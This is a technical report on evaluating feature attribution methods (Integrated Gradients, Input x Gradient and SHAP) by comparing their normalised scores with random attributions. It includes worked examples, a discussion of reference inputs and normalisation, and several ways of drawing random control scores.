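# Comparing feature attribution methods by their distance from random attributions

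## What a comparison with random attributions is meant to show

A feature attribution method explains a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input mattered to that output. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls these parts features. They can be pixels in an image or tokens (words and pieces of words) in a text. The attribution for an input with d features is the list of their d scores. Three widely used methods are Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from an "empty" input to the real one; Input x Gradient, which multiplies each feature's value by the model's sensitivity to it; and SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature over many combinations of the others.

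Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022) ran all three methods on the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!" in *ferret*, a paper introducing a software library for comparing attribution methods. The sentence mocks the film, but their sentiment classifier gave it a 0.92 probability of being positive. The table shows each token's score for the output "positive". Tokens with scores above zero pushed the model towards that output, and those with scores below zero pushed it away.

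| Token | SHAP | Input x Gradient | Integrated Gradients (multiplied by the input) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.35 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| movie | 0.12 | −0.09 | −0.15 |
| for | 0.05 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| a | 0.06 | 0.03 | −0.15 |
| great | 0.35 | 0.03 | −0.10 |
| nap | 0.00 | 0.11 | −0.24 |
| ! | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

All three columns explain the same output of the same model, but their scores differ. The SHAP column is easy to interpret. The two occurrences of "great" account for about 71% of the total absolute score and "nap" for none of it, which suggests that the classifier reacts to "great" regardless of the surrounding words. In the Integrated Gradients column, "nap" has the largest absolute score, and every token, including "great", counts against the output the model favoured. In the Input x Gradient column, the first "great" counts against "positive" and "nap" counts towards it.

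### Why nobody can simply check the scores

Attribution scores for a real model can't be checked against the true scores, because nobody has them. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trace this to the inaccessibility of a deep model's reasoning process. To write down the correct attribution, a researcher would already need the knowledge that the attribution was supposed to supply.

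Artificial problems partly avoid this difficulty. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) uses benchmark images in which the important pixels are known, and measures how far an attribution is from that known answer. These results apply to models trained on such images, and extending them to a sentiment classifier or a credit model requires a further argument.

Elsewhere researchers rely on proxies. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications that introduce or use automatic metrics for explanations, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, points out that each proxy rests on its own assumptions, so results vary across tasks and models. They can also vary on a single sentence. When Attanasio and colleagues removed the highest-scoring tokens from the nap sentence and recorded the average fall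 in the model's probability, SHAP scored much better than Integrated Gradients, 0.41 to 0.00. When they compared each method's ranking of the tokens with the effect of deleting tokens one at a time, Integrated Gradients scored better, 0.52 to 0.43.

In a comparison by Ju and colleagues, the choice of test decided which of three attribution methods ranked first, even though the model stayed the same. They altered words in a sentiment task according to each method's scores and measured how the model's prediction changed. When they deleted the important words, the method that computes its scores by deleting words ranked first. When they replaced the words with likely substitutes, the method based on substitution ranked first, and when they blanked the words out, the method based on blanking out words ranked first.

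A practitioner also can't rely on the consensus of several methods, because the methods often disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six methods, among them the three above. For a classifier of news texts, they took the top 11 words from each method and measured the share that two methods placed at the same rank. For most pairs of methods, that share was below 0.1. Input x Gradient and Integrated Gradients did agree strongly on a criminal-risk dataset with only seven features. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had run into disagreements in their own work. In a follow-up study, participants had to say which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. About a third of the time they cited the method's theory or publication date, and about as often the fit with their own intuition, neither of which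 is evidence about the model in question.

### The case for testing against chance

A comparison with random attributions has the more modest goal of checking whether a method's scores can be told apart from random draws. Scores from a random number generator don't depend on what the model does, so reading them gives no reason to change one's mind about the model. In symbols, P(M | A) = P(M), where A is the attribution and M is any statement about the model's behaviour. If nobody could tell a method's scores apart from random draws, even with the model at hand, the method would be just as uninformative, and there would be little point in testing it further.

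In the nap sentence, any random attribution that treats all seven tokens alike gives the two "great"s, on average, 2/7 of the total absolute score, or about 29%. SHAP gives them 71%, far above that average, while Input x Gradient gives them 28%. Without the 29% for comparison, a reader might take 28% as a sign that the model relied on "great". One share in one sentence is not enough to judge a method. An analyst needs a measure that uses the whole list of scores, and a rule for how large a difference chance alone would produce.

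The test also requires only the model, some inputs and a source of random numbers. It needs no true scores, because the random attribution replaces the known answer used in a benchmark like *XAI-TRIS*. A good attribution should therefore be far from the reference, whereas in such a benchmark it should be close. The test needs no human subjects either. Dembinsky and colleagues still regard experiments with people as the gold standard for whether explanations help, but such experiments take time and money. They also note that a person who sees an odd-looking explanation cannot tell whether the method or the model is at fault.

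A distance-based test checks a weaker condition than "indistinguishable from chance", because any distance captures some aspects of the scores and ignores others. If an analyst shuffled the SHAP scores among the seven tokens, the explanation would be ruined, but a distance computed only from the values, without regard to which token each belongs to, would not change. A small distance therefore shows only that the scores resemble random ones on that particular measure. An analyst would want the same result over many inputs and with more than one measure before calling a method uninformative.

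Random attributions also serve in this literature as a control on performance. The researcher puts the real and the random attribution to the same use and compares the results, rather than the scores themselves. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tests whether pointing out the most important sentence of an input makes it easier to predict how the language model Llama-3 will behave. The sentence that a real attribution method ranked first raised the rate of exactly correct predictions by 16.9 points. A sentence picked at random raised it by 4.5 points, so roughly a quarter of the apparent benefit came from pointing at any sentence at all. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses the same kind of control for images. Removing any pixels can change the model's prediction, because the resulting image looks unlike anything in the training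 data. The paper therefore treats randomly chosen pixels as a lower bound and reports how far real methods score from it. Unlike these controls, a distance between two attributions compares only their scores and does not show how well those scores perform.

### Two things called "baseline"

Much of the literature uses the word "baseline" for two unrelated parts of this test. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses it for the input from which Integrated Gradients starts, which for images is often entirely black, and treats it as a setting the analyst must choose. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the average of the data, a training example, and a blurred copy of the image as other common choices. Each of these baselines is meant to represent the absence of information, so that the method can compare the real input with it.

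In evaluation experiments, however, a baseline is usually a method that the one being tested ought to beat, and random attribution is the weakest such baseline. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) includes a random attribution named "Dirichlet Random", which draws a few large scores and many tiny ones at random. It is listed under "Reference Baselines", a heading that does not make the meaning of "baseline" clearer to a newcomer. The phrase "random baseline" is especially easy to misread, because it can also refer to a starting input for Integrated Gradients that is filled with random noise.

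In this report, a *reference input* is the empty input that Integrated Gradients and SHAP compare against, and a *random attribution* is a set of scores generated by chance, without using the model. Changing the reference input can change the real scores, but changing the random attribution changes only what the analyst compares them with.

### Distinct, faithful, plausible, useful

People who defend an attribution often conflate three claims. They may mean that its scores are distinct from random, in the sense just described. They may mean that it is faithful, so that its scores reflect what drives the model's output. Or they may mean that it is useful, so that seeing it helps a person perform better on a stated task. An attribution can be distinct from random without being faithful or useful, for reasons explained later. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*,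 found systematic patterns in the attributions of classifiers that had nothing to learn. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that Integrated Gradients and SHAP can fail to beat random guessing about a model's behaviour.

Faithfulness also differs from plausibility, which is how well an attribution matches what people expect or find convincing. Ju and colleagues trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, then replaced the questions with blanks. The model kept its original answer in 64% of cases. In many of those cases, a faithful attribution may have to give the words of the question very little weight, even though this would look absurd to a human reader, who cannot do the task without them.

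*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), from a group at the US Food and Drug Administration, illustrates plausibility with a heatmap that explains a diagnosis of pneumonia. The heatmap is plausible if it highlights the areas of the lungs where a radiologist would look for signs of the disease, even if the model based its decision on something else. The paper also describes the reverse case, in which a flawed classifier separates sick from healthy patients using patient information in the background of the image. A heatmap highlighting that information would be faithful to the model but implausible.

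Whether attribution scores are useful depends on who uses them and for what task. Attanasio and colleagues argue that the SHAP scores for the nap sentence can help researchers find a fault in the classifier, which tends to predict "positive" when a sentence contains the word "great", regardless of context. If developers who see such scores find more of these faults, or find them sooner, than developers who see only the model's outputs, the scores are useful for debugging. They might still not help a moderator decide whether to trust a particular label. As Lago and colleagues stress, only a study with people can establish usefulness, so they recommend first running checks that take fewer resources.

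Lago and colleagues would screen explanations for plausibility first and faithfulness afterwards. Their example of the background information suggests a problem with this order, because a plausibility screen could reject the heatmap that exposes the flawed classifier. A comparison with random attributions avoids that risk because it does not depend on human expectations.

The comparison has four steps: computing scores that are comparable across the three methods, choosing the random attributions, measuring the earth mover's distance between the real and random attributions (roughly, the least work needed to reshape one into the other), and comparing that distance with what chance alone would produce. The report then covers cases in which a large distance reflects nothing about the model, followed by the evidence on whether real attributions are better than random ones at describing models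 and helping people.

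## Computing comparable scores with the three methods

Each of the three methods explains a single number f(x), the output of a model f for an input x with features x₁ to x_d. For a classifier, f(x) might be the probability of one class. The methods' differences are easiest to see on a function small enough to work out by hand:

f(x) = x₁²x₂ + x₃

The input has four features, all equal to 1, and f does not depend on x₄. The output is 1 + 1 = 2. Methods that need a reference input use one with every feature set to 0, which gives an output of 0.

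### Three formulas and one example

For **Input x Gradient**, the model's sensitivity to a feature is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly:

score of feature i = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, explain the idea by analogy with linear models, where practitioners routinely inspect the product of each coefficient and its feature's value. In a deep network, the gradient takes the place of the coefficient. In the example, the four gradients are 2x₁x₂, x₁², 1 and 0, which equal 2, 1, 1 and 0 at (1, 1, 1, 1). Each is multiplied by a feature value of 1, so the scores are (2, 1, 1, 0).

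These scores add up to 4, twice the output. If x₁ and x₂ both rise by 1%, the product x₁²x₂ rises by about 3%, so Input x Gradient in effect counts that product three times and x₃ once.

The method needs a model with gradients, but no explicit reference input. It also takes little compute. *ABLE* (2026), which compares language models by their attributions, chose it partly because it needs only one forward and one backward pass.

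For **Integrated Gradients**, the path from the reference input x′ to the real input x is a straight line, and an integral adds up the gradients along it:

score of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the reference input to 1 at the real one. In the example, every feature equals α at each point on the line, so the gradients are 2α², α², 1 and 0. Integrating them from 0 to 1 gives 2/3, 1/3, 1 and 0. Each feature differs from its reference value by 1, so these integrals are also the scores, and they add up to 2. Computing the scores for a real network requires gradients at many points, usually 20 to 300 according to Sundararajan and colleagues.

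**SHAP** is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in a set S are present. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give an equivalent procedure that is easier to follow: add the features one at a time in a random order, credit each with the change in output when it joins, and average over all orders.

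In the example, an absent feature takes its reference value of 0. Adding x₃ always raises the output by 1, while adding x₄ has no effect. Adding x₁ raises the output by 1 if x₂ is already present and by 0 otherwise. Since x₂ comes before x₁ in half of the 24 possible orders, x₁ scores 1/2, and by the same reasoning so does x₂. The formula gives the same score for x₁. Only the sets containing x₂ contribute, and their weights are 1/12 each for {2}, {2, 3} and {2, 4} and 1/4 for {2, 3, 4}, which add up to 1/2.

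| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Sum | Normalised attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input x Gradient | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | (1/3, 1/6, 1/2, 0) |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0) |

The last column shows each absolute score divided by the sum of the absolute scores. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ twice the score of x₂ because the square makes the function twice as steep in x₁ as in x₂ all along the line. The square doesn't affect the Shapley values because their calculation only sets x₁ to 0 or 1, and squaring leaves both unchanged.

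### Estimating Shapley values

An exact Shapley calculation needs the model's output for every subset of features, which is 16 outputs for the example, 128 for the seven tokens of the nap sentence, and more than 10³⁰ for a text of 100 tokens. So in practice, "SHAP" usually refers to one of several estimators.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced KernelSHAP, which switches random subsets of features on and off, records the model's outputs, and fits a weighted linear regression to them. The fitted coefficients are the estimated scores. With four features, each subset of one or three features gets a weight of 1/4 and each subset of two gets 1/8, and the regression must match the model exactly when all features are off and when all are on. With these weights, a regression on all the subsets gives the Shapley values. KernelSHAP needs only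 the model's outputs, so it also works on models without gradients.

DeepSHAP, from the same paper, requires access to the network's internals. It computes contributions for small components of the network and passes them backwards from the output to the input. This is fast, but the scores can depend on the network's implementation. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with the product x₁x₂x₃, where all features are 1 and the reference values are 0. The exact Shapley values are 1/3 each. The layer-by-layer calculation gives (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) if the network multiplies x₁ by x₂ first, and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) if it multiplies x₂ by x₃ first.

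GradientSHAP is closer to Integrated Gradients than to the other two estimators. It uses a calculation that *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* calls expected gradients. The method draws a random reference input and a random point on the line from it to the real input, multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between the two inputs, and averages the results over many draws. With a single reference input of zero, this average converges to the Integrated Gradients scores in the example, (2/3, 1/3, 1, 0). A comparison of Integrated Gradients with GradientSHAP is therefore between two closely related methods, but readers cannot tell this if the write-up names only "SHAP". GradientSHAP's appeal is its speed. On short tweets, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*,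 measured 0.05 seconds per text for GradientSHAP and 0.45 for Integrated Gradients with 300 steps.

SHAP implementations also differ in how they handle an absent feature. The worked example replaces it with a single reference value, which Sundararajan and Najmi call Baseline Shapley. Another option is to average over many reference inputs. Lundberg and Lee's own definition averages the model's output over inputs that share the present features' values. That keeps the inputs realistic, but it can give credit to a feature the model never uses. In an example by Sundararajan and Najmi, a model computes y² and ignores x, but in the data the rare value x = 5 always comes with y = 5. For that input, x gets half the credit, 11.25 out of 22.5. Under this definition, even x₄ in the worked example might get a score above zero. According to Sarpong and Commey, averaging over reference inputs and conditioning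 on the present features agree only when the features are independent, which the words of a sentence are not.

### Saturation

A gradient describes the model only near the input. If the output has levelled off there, the gradient is close to zero even when the feature was decisive. This problem is called saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate it with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat after that. For an input of 2 and a reference input of 0, the feature accounts for the entire change in output, from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so Input x Gradient gives the feature a score of 2 × 0 = 0.

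Integrated Gradients also covers the sloping part. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the integral is 1/2 and the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1. The Shapley value is also 1, because it compares the outputs at the two ends directly. Classifiers with very high-confidence outputs are prone to saturation. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* examined an image classifier whose output for the correct class rose early on the path from the reference input to the real image and then barely changed.

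### The axiomatic case for Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for their method from axioms because they could not think of an empirical test that distinguished a bad attribution from a badly behaved model or from the side effects of altering the input. They started with two requirements, sensitivity and implementation invariance. Sensitivity means that if the input and the reference input differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. Input x Gradient fails this requirement, as the saturation example shows. Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same output for every possible input must get the same attributions. DeepLIFT, on which DeepSHAP builds, fails this requirement, while *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP as satisfying it. The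 DeepSHAP results for x₁x₂x₃ suggest that exact Shapley values satisfy it but not every estimator does.

A feature the model ignores must also score zero, and the attribution for a weighted sum of two models must be the same weighted sum of their attributions. The last requirement, completeness, is that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). Integrated Gradients meets all of these requirements. Among methods that follow a single path from the reference input to the real one, only Integrated Gradients always treats interchangeable features alike.

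The restriction to a single path matters because the Shapley value also qualifies if averaging over several paths is allowed. For the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with an input of (1, 3) and a reference input of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value gives each number 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective". Sundararajan and Najmi later found an additional axiom for each method that singles it out. The one for Integrated Gradients requires scores to be proportional to feature values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the reference input is zero. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, the same five-to-one ratio as the features, while the Shapley value gives 170 and 46. This axiom gives an analyst with no prior view on proportionality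 little reason to prefer Integrated Gradients.

Some interpretability researchers doubt that completeness is worth having, and the worked example gives them some support. Setting any one of x₁, x₂ or x₃ to zero lowers the output by 1. These three effects add up to 3, although the output is only 2, because x₁ and x₂ are both necessary for the same unit. Completeness requires a method to divide that unit between them, but the function doesn't determine whether the shares should be 2/3 and 1/3 or 1/2 each. The sceptics also see no reason why an explanation of the real input should depend on the model's slope near the reference input. Defenders of completeness reply that scores don't divide the output among the inputs unless their total is constrained.

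This dispute matters less for a comparison with random attributions than one might expect, because normalising makes every attribution add up to 1 whether or not the method is complete. But normalising may not remove the distortion that made the original sum wrong. In the example, Input x Gradient still gives x₁ and x₂ together 75% of the normalised total, while the other two methods give them 50%.

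### Which output to explain

Sarpong and Commey conclude that every feature attribution method makes assumptions, and recommend that studies report theirs. The first assumption is the choice of which output to explain. A language model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and an attribution usually explains only one number derived from these probabilities. The choice of output can change which words appear influential. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) used a gradient-based method to find which words of a prompt influenced LLaMA-3.2's next-word predictions. The influential word was "Columbia" for the prediction "liberal", and "the South" was the influential phrase for "conservative".

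For a single target word, an analyst can explain its logit (the raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities), its probability or the logarithm of its probability. The logit doesn't account for competing words, so a token that raises every logit equally gets a high attribution score without making the target more likely. For Input x Gradient, the probability and its logarithm give the same normalised attribution, because their gradients at the input differ only by a constant factor. For Integrated Gradients, that factor changes along the line from the baseline to the input, so the two attributions can differ.

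The analyst also has to decide how to handle words that span several tokens. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) explains only the first token of such a word, which discards whatever influenced the rest. *ABLE* adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, which keeps that information but merges it into one number. Whatever the analyst decides, all three methods have to explain the same output, or their scores may differ because of the output chosen rather than the method.

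### The reference input

Integrated Gradients and SHAP explain the difference between two outputs, so changing the reference input changes the difference they explain. Suppose the reference value of x₃ in the worked example is 1 instead of 0. The output at the reference input is then 1, which leaves a difference of 1 to divide among the features, and x₃ gets none of it. Integrated Gradients gives (2/3, 1/3, 0, 0) and the Shapley value is (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0). Input x Gradient still gives (2, 1, 1, 0). *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) describes the general rule for methods that follow a path from the reference input to the real input. The reference input fixes the total attribution, and the path can only change how that total is divided among the features.

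A feature that equals its reference value scores zero, however important it is. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a patient whose blood sugar is 0, a fatal level. If the reference value is also zero, blood sugar scores zero even when it is the reason the model predicts high risk. Input x Gradient has no stated reference input, but it also gives a zero-valued feature a score of zero because it multiplies the gradient by the feature's value.

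A language model represents each token as an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested an embedding of all zeros as the reference input, and *DBR* (2025), which searches for misleading shortcut words in text classifiers, still uses it. The other common choices are the embeddings of the padding token, which fills up short texts, and the mask token, which stands for a hidden word.

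Aghababaei and colleagues compared these three, and the average of all embeddings, on a model that rates how goal-directed a text is. The model builds on RoBERTa, an older language model that reads a whole text at once. They removed or kept the highest-scoring words and recorded how the rating changed. The mask token consistently did worst, though by a small margin, and the other three were about equal. They chose zeros mainly because the model's output for an all-zero text was closest to zero across most text lengths, so the scores add up to roughly the rating itself.

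Zeros look less safe as a reference input for today's generative models. Liu and colleagues traced the gradients of LLaMA-3.2 along the line from zero embeddings to a real prompt. Near the zero end, where the input resembles no text the model has ever processed, the gradients were large and fell almost entirely on the first few tokens, which transformers tend to attend to regardless of their content. These gradients dominated the integral, so the early tokens got high scores and "Columbia" got a very low one. The problem that sceptics feared with slopes near the reference input does occur in a real model, although Liu and colleagues traced only one prompt in detail.

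Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue for a similar conclusion in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Their model, Steerling-8B, learned to write by filling in masked tokens, so its mask embedding represents the absence of information. They use this embedding as the reference input and point out that models trained only to predict the next token have no equivalent, since they never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing text. The poor result for the mask token in RoBERTa, which was also trained with masks, need not contradict this. RoBERTa's training hid only a small share of each text, so a text made up entirely of masks would have been unfamiliar too. The result seems to depend on whether the model was trained on inputs like the reference input and the points between it and the actual input.

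Several recent papers replace only part of the input. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), a test of models that process images and text, keeps the formatting tokens around the prompt and replaces the user's words with padding, or with the end-of-text token if the model has no padding token. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) masks the prompt but keeps the text generated so far, so the scores explain what the prompt added. Both approaches leave the unreplaced tokens unexplained, because the scores of those tokens are zero or close to it by construction. Input x Gradient would still give those tokens a score, so an analyst should drop them from all three attributions before normalising to make the comparison fair.

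None of this establishes a single correct reference input for a model that predicts the next token. It is sensible to use the same one for Integrated Gradients and SHAP, then repeat the whole comparison with a second. Another option is to average over many random reference inputs. This did better than elaborate curved paths in Kavak and Wachinger's experiments with image classifiers, but random text is not a direct equivalent of random pixels.

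### Steps and samples

A computer approximates the integral in Integrated Gradients by averaging the gradient at a limited number of points. The table shows how this approximation affects the worked example when the computer takes the gradient at the end of each step.

| Steps | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum | Error in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 100% |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 10% |
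| 20 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4% |
| 300 | 0.670 | 0.335 | 1.00 | 2.005 | 0.25% |

With one step and a reference input of zero, Integrated Gradients is the same as Input x Gradient, so using too few steps makes the two methods look more alike than they are. Taking the gradient at the middle of each step greatly reduces the error, to 0.2% with eight steps for this function. The error may be larger for a language model, which is less smooth.

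Even critics of completeness can use it here, because the gap between the sum of the scores and f(x) − f(x′) shows the numerical error. A small gap suggests that the scores are accurate but doesn't prove it, since errors in different features can cancel. The number of steps varies widely between papers. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* used 8, Liu and colleagues used 20, and Aghababaei and colleagues chose 300, beyond which their error fell little. Their tests of removing or keeping the top words gave nearly the same results with any number of steps from 50 up. But those tests use only the order of the scores, while a distance between attributions also uses their sizes, so it requires the stricter check of the completeness gap.

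For KernelSHAP and GradientSHAP, the corresponding setting is the number of random samples. With too few samples, the scores change noticeably from one run to the next, which matters when judging a distance against chance. The completeness check can't detect this noise in KernelSHAP, because the regression forces the scores to add up correctly however few samples it uses.

### From embeddings to tokens

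Input x Gradient and Integrated Gradients produce one number for every dimension of a token's embedding, and the analyst has to combine these into one score per token. Some papers add them up, while others take the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squares. The choice can reverse the ranking of two tokens. Suppose one token has the values 3 and −3 in two dimensions, and another has 1 and 1. Adding gives 0 and 2, so the second token gets all of the normalised attribution. The norm gives 4.24 and 1.41, so the first token gets 75%.

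Adding keeps the sign and preserves completeness, but opposite effects within a token cancel out. The norm keeps the size of the effects but discards their sign, so it can't show that a token counts against an output. Rotating the embedding axes can also change the norm, but not the sum. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains how wide a range of probabilities a language model gives an answer, uses the norm to rank tokens and the signed sum to check the calculation. *DBR* and Liu and colleagues use the norm for Integrated Gradients, and *Real Images, Worse Judgments* uses the sum.

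The sum is better for a comparison that includes SHAP. SHAP usually switches a whole token on or off, so it directly gives each token one signed score. That score isn't comparable with a norm, which is never negative.

The methods must also score the same units. For example, RoBERTa splits "unmotivated" into three tokens, and Aghababaei and colleagues add up the token scores to get a score for the word. Summing makes the result easier to read but hides any differences among the token scores.

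### Signs and normalisation

Comparing attributions as distributions requires non-negative scores. Analysts usually take absolute values, which hides whether a feature counted for or against the output. In the nap sentence, Input x Gradient gave the first "Great" and "nap" scores of equal size but opposite sign. After taking absolute values and normalising, each has 22% of the total. Analysts should combine embedding dimensions and word pieces before taking absolute values, so that scores of opposite sign can still cancel.

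Another solution is to keep only the scores that agree with the model's output, as Aghababaei and colleagues do when they display their results. This discards all the evidence against the output and can leave nothing to normalise, as with the Integrated Gradients scores of the nap sentence, which are all negative. An analyst who cares about direction can instead treat the positive and negative scores as two separate distributions and compare each with its random counterpart.

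Dividing the absolute scores by their total then puts the three methods on the same scale, as in *Real Images, Worse Judgments*. This discards the size of the effect. Scores of (0.002, 0.001, 0.001, 0) become (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0), the same as the Input x Gradient scores in the worked example, even if the differences among them are only rounding error. For a fully saturated input, Input x Gradient gives zero everywhere, so the division is impossible. It is therefore worth recording the total before dividing, and reporting how many inputs had a total at or near zero instead of dropping them without comment.

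## Choosing the random attributions

There are many ways to draw random scores. Each preserves some properties of the real attribution and leaves the others to chance, and a difference between real and random scores can come from any property left to chance. One such property is placement, meaning which feature has which score. Another is concentration, meaning how much of the total a few features have. A simple measure of concentration is the sum of the squared shares in the normalised attribution. For the seven tokens of the nap sentence, this sum is 1 if one token has the whole total and 1/7, or about 0.14, if all seven have equal shares.

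The table shows the normalised SHAP scores for that sentence and an example of each kind of random attribution. The last column gives the average concentration over many draws.

| Scores | Great | movie | for | a | great | nap | ! | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP (real) | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Uniform | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
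| Gaussian | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Dirichlet(0.05) | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| Dirichlet(1) | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Dirichlet(10) | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| SHAP, shuffled | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Flat vector | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

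### Independent uniform or Gaussian scores

The simplest method is to draw a number between 0 and 1 for each feature and divide each one by the total. The uniform row comes from the numbers 0.62, 0.18, 0.91, 0.44, 0.07, 0.73 and 0.35, which add up to 3.30. For random scores with signs, an analyst can draw from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero, then take absolute values before normalising. The width of the distribution doesn't matter, because normalising cancels it.

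Uniform draws preserve only the number of features, so comparing real scores with them also tests how concentrated the scores are. The average concentration of uniform draws is 0.19. For the nap sentence, the concentration of the real scores is 0.28 for SHAP, 0.17 for Input x Gradient and 0.16 for Integrated Gradients. SHAP might therefore differ from uniform draws merely because its scores are more concentrated, even if it had picked the wrong tokens.

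A similar problem arises when a test uses the scores themselves to decide how much text to keep. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, use uniform random scores as a control for language models. In an existing test they examine, each token is kept with a probability equal to its score. Uniform scores keep half the text on average, while a method with lower scores keeps less and may do worse for that reason alone. Huang and Chan therefore raise each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text. To keep a fifth of the text, for example, uniform scores need a power of about 4.

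### Dirichlet draws

Draws from a Dirichlet distribution are non-negative and add up to 1, so they are already normalised attributions, like the scores of the three methods that *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compares on tabular data. To make a draw, an analyst samples one number per feature from a gamma distribution with shape parameter α and divides each number by their total.

The parameter α controls concentration. A low value gives a few large scores and many tiny ones, and a high value gives nearly equal scores. At α = 1, every possible normalised attribution is equally likely. For d features, the average share is always 1/d, and the average concentration is

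(α + 1) / (dα + 1).

The formula also shows that the same α gives less concentrated attributions for longer inputs. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* uses α = 0.05 to control for arbitrary selection of sentences and for sparsity. Its prompts average about 15 sentences, which gives a concentration of 0.6, equivalent to an equal split among one or two sentences. For a text of 512 tokens, the same α gives 0.04, equivalent to an equal split among about 25 tokens. Copying 0.05 without checking the number of features may therefore produce a much less sparse control.

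The control in that paper also shows that chance performance can be below zero, so a baseline of zero can be too high. The researchers measured how well the model's new answer supported a sentence from its original one, first with only the selected sentences of the prompt kept and then with only those sentences removed. For Llama-3.1, the random control scored 0.41 when its sentences were kept and 0.65 when they were removed, a gap of −0.24. A likely reason is that a sparse control selects few sentences, so keeping only those loses most of the prompt, while removing them leaves most of it intact.

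To match a method's sparsity, an analyst can average its concentration s over many inputs with d features and solve the formula for α:

α = (1 − s) / (ds − 1).

As an illustration, this gives about 0.8 for SHAP, 4 for Input x Gradient and 7 for Integrated Gradients on the nap sentence alone. At α = 0.05, even SHAP's scores would look unusually spread out. The Dirichlet distribution can also favour some features over others. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that gives a third of the features 60% to 80% of the total on average, and compares the disagreement between repeated SHAP runs against it.

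### Shuffling the method's own scores

An analyst can also keep the real scores and randomly reassign them to the features. In the table, shuffling the SHAP scores lowers the share of the two "great"s from 71% to 11%. Shuffling preserves the score values and therefore their concentration, so the comparison tests only placement, meaning which feature gets which score. A distance that ignores placement is useless here because it is always zero between an attribution and its shuffle.

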